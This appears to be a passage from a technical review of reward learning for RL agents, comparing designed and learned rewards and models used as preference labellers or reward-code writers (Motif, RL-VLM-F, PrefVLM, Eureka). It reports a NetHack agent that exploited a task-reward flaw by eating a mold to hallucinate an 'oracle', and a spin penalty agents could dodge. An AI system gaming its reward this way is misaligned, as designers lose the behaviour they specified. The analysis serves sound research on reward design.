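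With λ at 0.2, the robot reached the goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. Further tests showed that this depends on how the learned part is trained. The last column comes from three annotators who compared pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced them:

| Training of the learned part, with λ at 0.2 | Success | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
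| Comparisons only | 65% | 23% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Comparisons and a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards | 82% | 82% |
| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 73% | 80% |

A learned part trained only on comparisons did not help the robot succeed, and the annotators usually preferred the other run. One likely cause is that comparisons of whole runs barely constrain the reward for each step, so the network can produce erratic values that interfere with the task reward. The penalty favours small, steady values.

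This is closer to a direct trial than the drone or Gran Turismo experiments are. In a direct trial, people would judge agents trained on learned and designed rewards without knowing which is which. But Nayak and colleagues don't make clear which policy each variant was compared with, so we can't tell from the last column whether people preferred the designed reward. The tests were also small, with 30 runs per method across four layouts.

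The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, described earlier, is another hybrid, in which the learned part corrects mistakes in the designed part. People compare whole runs instead of clips, partly because their judgements of short clips may not follow the model the algorithm assumes. For cases where the return is a weighted sum of known features, the researchers proved that the method's total loss from imperfect policies grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An existing method that learns the reward from scratch has the same guarantee up to a constant factor, so the evidence for starting with a designed reward comes from the experiments, where repair needed far fewer comparisons.

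### Where designed rewards remain better

Designed rewards have a clear advantage when the goal is easy to measure. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's default reward landed on the pad every time, while those trained on the best learned reward did so 70% of the time. In the same study, Hopper agents earned an average return of about 1,000 when trained on rewards learned from six or seven people's ratings of runs, which were converted into thousands of comparisons per person. Agents trained on the benchmark reward reached 2,540. If a sensor can detect success, comparisons mostly add error to information the designer already has.

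Designers can also set the exact size of a reward or penalty. In the driving example, ranking risky driving against staying parked showed that the crash penalty must exceed 90 points, but only because the person knew the risk of a crash was 10%. Someone who watches a single run of the risky driver will see a safe journey nine times out of ten and may prefer it to a parked car. A designer who knows how likely and how bad a crash is can write both into the reward. It was similarly hard to learn the value of the rescued divers in Seaquest from comparisons.

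Finally, a handwritten reward can include things that viewers can't see, such as jitter in a drone's commands. In the powerloop task, a hybrid reward could keep the handwritten penalty for jitter and use people's comparisons only to learn how the loop should look.

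## Can a language or vision model give the comparisons or write the reward?

A model trained on text and images from the internet can replace the human labeller by picking the better of two clips, after which reward learning proceeds as before. It can also replace the human designer by writing the reward as a program. Researchers began testing both approaches in earnest in 2023.

### A language model as labeller

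Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to label play in NetHack, a dungeon game about exploring, fighting monsters and collecting items. On 10% to 20% of screens the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens." Their method has three stages:

1. Agents that are learning to maximise the game score play about 10,000 episodes, and the system draws pairs of screens from them.
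2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, receives only the two messages. It writes down what it knows about NetHack, discusses the messages, and picks one or neither.
3. A reward network trains on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a new agent trains on the frozen reward.

The system also divides the reward for a message by N^β, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. If β is 1, the tenth opened door earns a tenth as much as the first. This discourages the kind of repetition that trapped Atari agents in reward pits.

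An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It killed more monsters and lived longer, while the score-trained agent hurried down to levels it was too weak for. The score still had some influence, because the recordings came from agents that were learning to maximise it.

Klissarov and colleagues added the learned reward to a task reward of 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed peacefully near a monster until the monster looked like the oracle, which the environment counted as success. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. With the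 learned reward added, the agent learned to survive and fight well enough to exploit the flaw in the task reward.

### A vision-language model as labeller

Robots don't print messages about what they are doing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, therefore used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A person writes one line about the goal, such as minimising the distance between a cube and a hole. Training then follows PEBBLE, with these steps in place of the human labeller:

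1. The system draws two random images from the agent's stored experience.
2. The model describes both images and compares how well each achieves the goal.
3. A further prompt repeats that answer and asks for a label, which can be the first image, the second, or no difference.
4. The system discards the "no difference" answers and trains the reward network on the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. On six of them, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents trained on synthetic labels from the benchmark reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

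Asking the model for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison gave worse results on every task. On the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, and the reward network learned to output 0 everywhere. The problem may be more with fine-grained scores than with absolute judgements. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks the model for ratings, and reports that ratings make better use of the model's feedback than comparisons do.

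The method judges single images, so it suits tasks in which a still picture shows the robot's progress. *VARP* (2025) tries to ease this limitation by drawing the robot's path on the final image. In three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the robot arm transparent, which is easy only in a simulator, so that the model would focus on the object.

### How accurate are the labels?

Wang and colleagues found more correct labels than incorrect ones on every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. Smaller models can do much worse. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took 100 images per task from expert runs and had a model compare every pair in both orders. They used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for the first four tasks in the table and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion,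 for the last three, which take place in a simulated kitchen:

| Task | Labels that matched the simulator | Labels that favoured the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | 81% |
| Open a window | 55% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 48% | 93% |
| Open a door | 49% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 75% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | 41% |
| Turn on a light | 60% | 56% |

Always choosing the second image would score 49.5%, so the drawer and door labels were worthless. Ovis2 mostly picked whichever image came second.

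The window labels were more useful than their 55% accuracy suggests, because asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would have left far fewer but much more accurate labels. To prefer the same image in both orders, the model must pick the first position once. It picked that position only 639 times, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, or 13%, got consistent answers. The model also gave about 520 more correct labels than it would have by always choosing the second image. That surplus must come from consistent pairs, since an inconsistent pair always gets one right and one wrong answer, so at least 90% of the consistent answers were correct. Müller and Kudenko didn't train on labels filtered this way.

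All these figures measure agreement with a simulator's reward or progress measure, not with people. *PRIMT* (2025) did compare model and human labels, for the same 200 pairs of runs from a button-pressing task. The vision-language model generally matched the human experts more often when the two runs looked more different. *R2S-Eval* (2026) also checks a model's choices between robot videos against human judgement, but it uses those choices to rank finished policies, not to train new ones.

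### Working with unreliable labels

#### Model labels as shaping

Müller and Kudenko limited the damage from bad labels by using the learned network only as a potential for reward shaping. The robot earns 1 point per step once the object is in place, and the network's output, mapped to between 0 and 0.9, is used as the potential. Because the shaping is potential-based, wrong labels can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

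When the researchers replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer, the agent still learned to open the door. Adding the learned reward directly to the success reward, as in RL-VLM-F, interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. On the button task, the shaped agent learned faster than one trained on the benchmark's hand-designed reward, although only 59% of the labels were correct. The method needs a reliable success signal, which many tasks in this field lack.

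#### Model labels with human corrections

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, kept people in the loop for uncertain cases. Their method, PrefVLM, uses an older kind of vision-language model that measures how closely an image matches a sentence. It adds up the matches over a 50-step clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. The system then checks how probable each label is under the current reward model:

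- If the label is probable enough, the system keeps it.
- If its probability is below 0.1%, the system assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- If it falls in between, the pair may go to a person, within a fixed budget.

The person's answers train both the reward model and a few added layers of the vision-language model. On five Meta-World tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. When the researchers started from a model already adapted to a related task, 500 labels were enough. Needing 1,000 fewer labels would save about 80 minutes at the rate of 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari clips.

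Training on the model's labels alone failed, and filtering them did not help. The filter relies on the reward model to find errors, but a reward model trained only on bad labels has learned the same errors. Ghosh and colleagues don't say who supplied the labels they call human, or how accurate the model's labels were. The labels saved may therefore have been synthetic, and people might agree with the model more or less often than the synthetic labels did.

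#### Rankings instead of pairs

A model can attempt to rank five similar images in one request, a task a person may struggle with. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images at a time. They fitted the reward with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller repeatedly picks the best remaining image. As in Bradley-Terry, the probability of picking an image is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the labeller has a 67% chance of picking the best image first and then a 73% chance of picking the better of the other two, so the chance of a correct ranking is 49%.

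The table shows average success over five training runs. The Oracle is the paper's reference agent, presumably trained with the simulator's own reward:

| Labels | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, two requests each (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one request each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
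| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

A ranking of four images implies six comparisons, so both ranking methods had six times as many comparisons as the pairwise methods. It is unclear whether the extra comparisons made a difference, because the standard errors for the model-labelled agents on the door and button tasks are 8 to 21 points. Plackett-Luce was not significantly better than splitting the rankings into pairs at any length after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

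Labels from a current model replaced the simulator's reward on one task and fell far short on two. Katkuri and colleagues had also picked tasks whose completion is easy to see, after trying several camera positions. No policy succeeded in preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Müller and Kudenko got useful shaping from a Qwen3-VL of the same size, so a labeller too weak to define a task may still help an agent explore.

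### A language model as reward designer

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards as Python code. The system needs a description of the task, the simulator's source code without its reward, and a fitness function, which is a program that scores a finished policy. It then repeats this loop five times:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one that runs without errors.
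3. The fitness function scores the agents, and the system keeps the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward's code and a summary of its training, then writes 16 revisions.

The summary lists the value of each part of the reward at several points in training. If a penalty for spinning never changes, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or remove it. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, its final rewards scored 28.6% lower on average across nine of the tasks.

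Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks against the benchmarks' own rewards, which reinforcement learning researchers had written. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which Eureka equalled or beat the expert reward (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other).

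Eureka used the same fitness function to guide its search and to score the final result. For 20 of the tasks, this function recorded only success or failure. Eureka ran the search five times per task, so it could test up to 400 rewards on the measure used for the final comparison, while the expert rewards stayed fixed. The learning algorithm's settings favoured the expert rewards, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the settings for those rewards. The result shows that a program can find a reward that raises a known score more than experts' existing rewards do, but not that people would prefer the resulting behaviour.

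In a smaller experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and gave GPT-4 written criticism in place of the automatic summary. Twenty other people then compared videos of the resulting agent and one trained with the original Eureka reward, shown in random order. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human criticism. It ran slightly slower but had a more stable gait, which the fitness function had not measured.

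#### Later systems

Several successors try to give the reward-writing model better information. In *RDA* (2026), the model reviews the agent's behaviour visually to find which part of a task went wrong, whereas Eureka gives the model only numbers. Text2Reward uses written human feedback, and its rewards matched or beat expert ones on most of 17 tasks, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026).

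Other systems combine code with comparisons. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes R\*, in which a language model writes both the reward and programs that compare clips. The system fits the numbers in the reward to those comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ma and colleagues suspect that human designers are good at naming relevant variables but less good at combining them. If language models are similar, it makes sense to have them choose the variables and to fit the numbers from comparisons. The same review covers a system for a racing agent that searches for a reward without a fitness function, and trains the agent only with the candidates that agree best with earlier preferences.

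Researchers also try to reduce the training needed to search for a reward. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which revises reward code using feedback on recorded runs, without training an agent in every round. But many searches still need many training runs. *MLREF* (2026), which uses the current model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives the tree-search method it compares against 80 training runs, the same budget as one Eureka search.

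### Comparing the two approaches

**Whose preferences count.** In both approaches, a person's wishes enter mainly through a short text, and the model infers the rest from its training. In Motif, the agent collected more than twice as much gold when the prompt included a line favouring gold, and made 150% more kills when it included one favouring combat. But when the oracle prompt was reworded with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon instead of hallucinating in the game. Eureka uses a fitness function to choose the final reward, so the result mostly reflects the wishes of whoever wrote that function.

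Shuffling the order of each pair turns a model's preference for the second image into random noise, but it doesn't help when the model misreads the scene, for example by mistaking which cupboard door the task is about. Reward code can use only quantities that the simulator makes available, and it inherits any gap in the fitness function. A 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, summarised by Müller and Kudenko, found that learning from model preferences worked best overall but produced noisy rewards that sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Code was limited by its need for a useful symbolic description of the environment.

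Labelling comparisons with a model takes many requests but only one training run. In Katkuri and colleagues' experiments, a run took 728 requests when each pair was labelled with a single request, and 1,456 with RL-VLM-F. Eureka tries fewer rewards, at most 400 per task, but has to train an agent on each one whose code executes. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after every trial, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

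**Reading and correcting the result.** A reward network has to be tested to find out what it favours, while anyone who can program can read reward code. One of the rewards that Ma and colleagues print, for turning an object in a robot hand, subtracts 0.2 times this penalty whenever the object's spin exceeds 0.5:

penalty = exp(−5 × (spin − 0.5))

The penalty shrinks as the spin increases, from 0.12 points at a spin of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5, so the agent can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object faster. A designer who spots this can fix it by editing one line. Correcting the same mistake in a reward network would take new comparisons between slow and fast spins, and someone would first have to notice the problem in the agent's behaviour.
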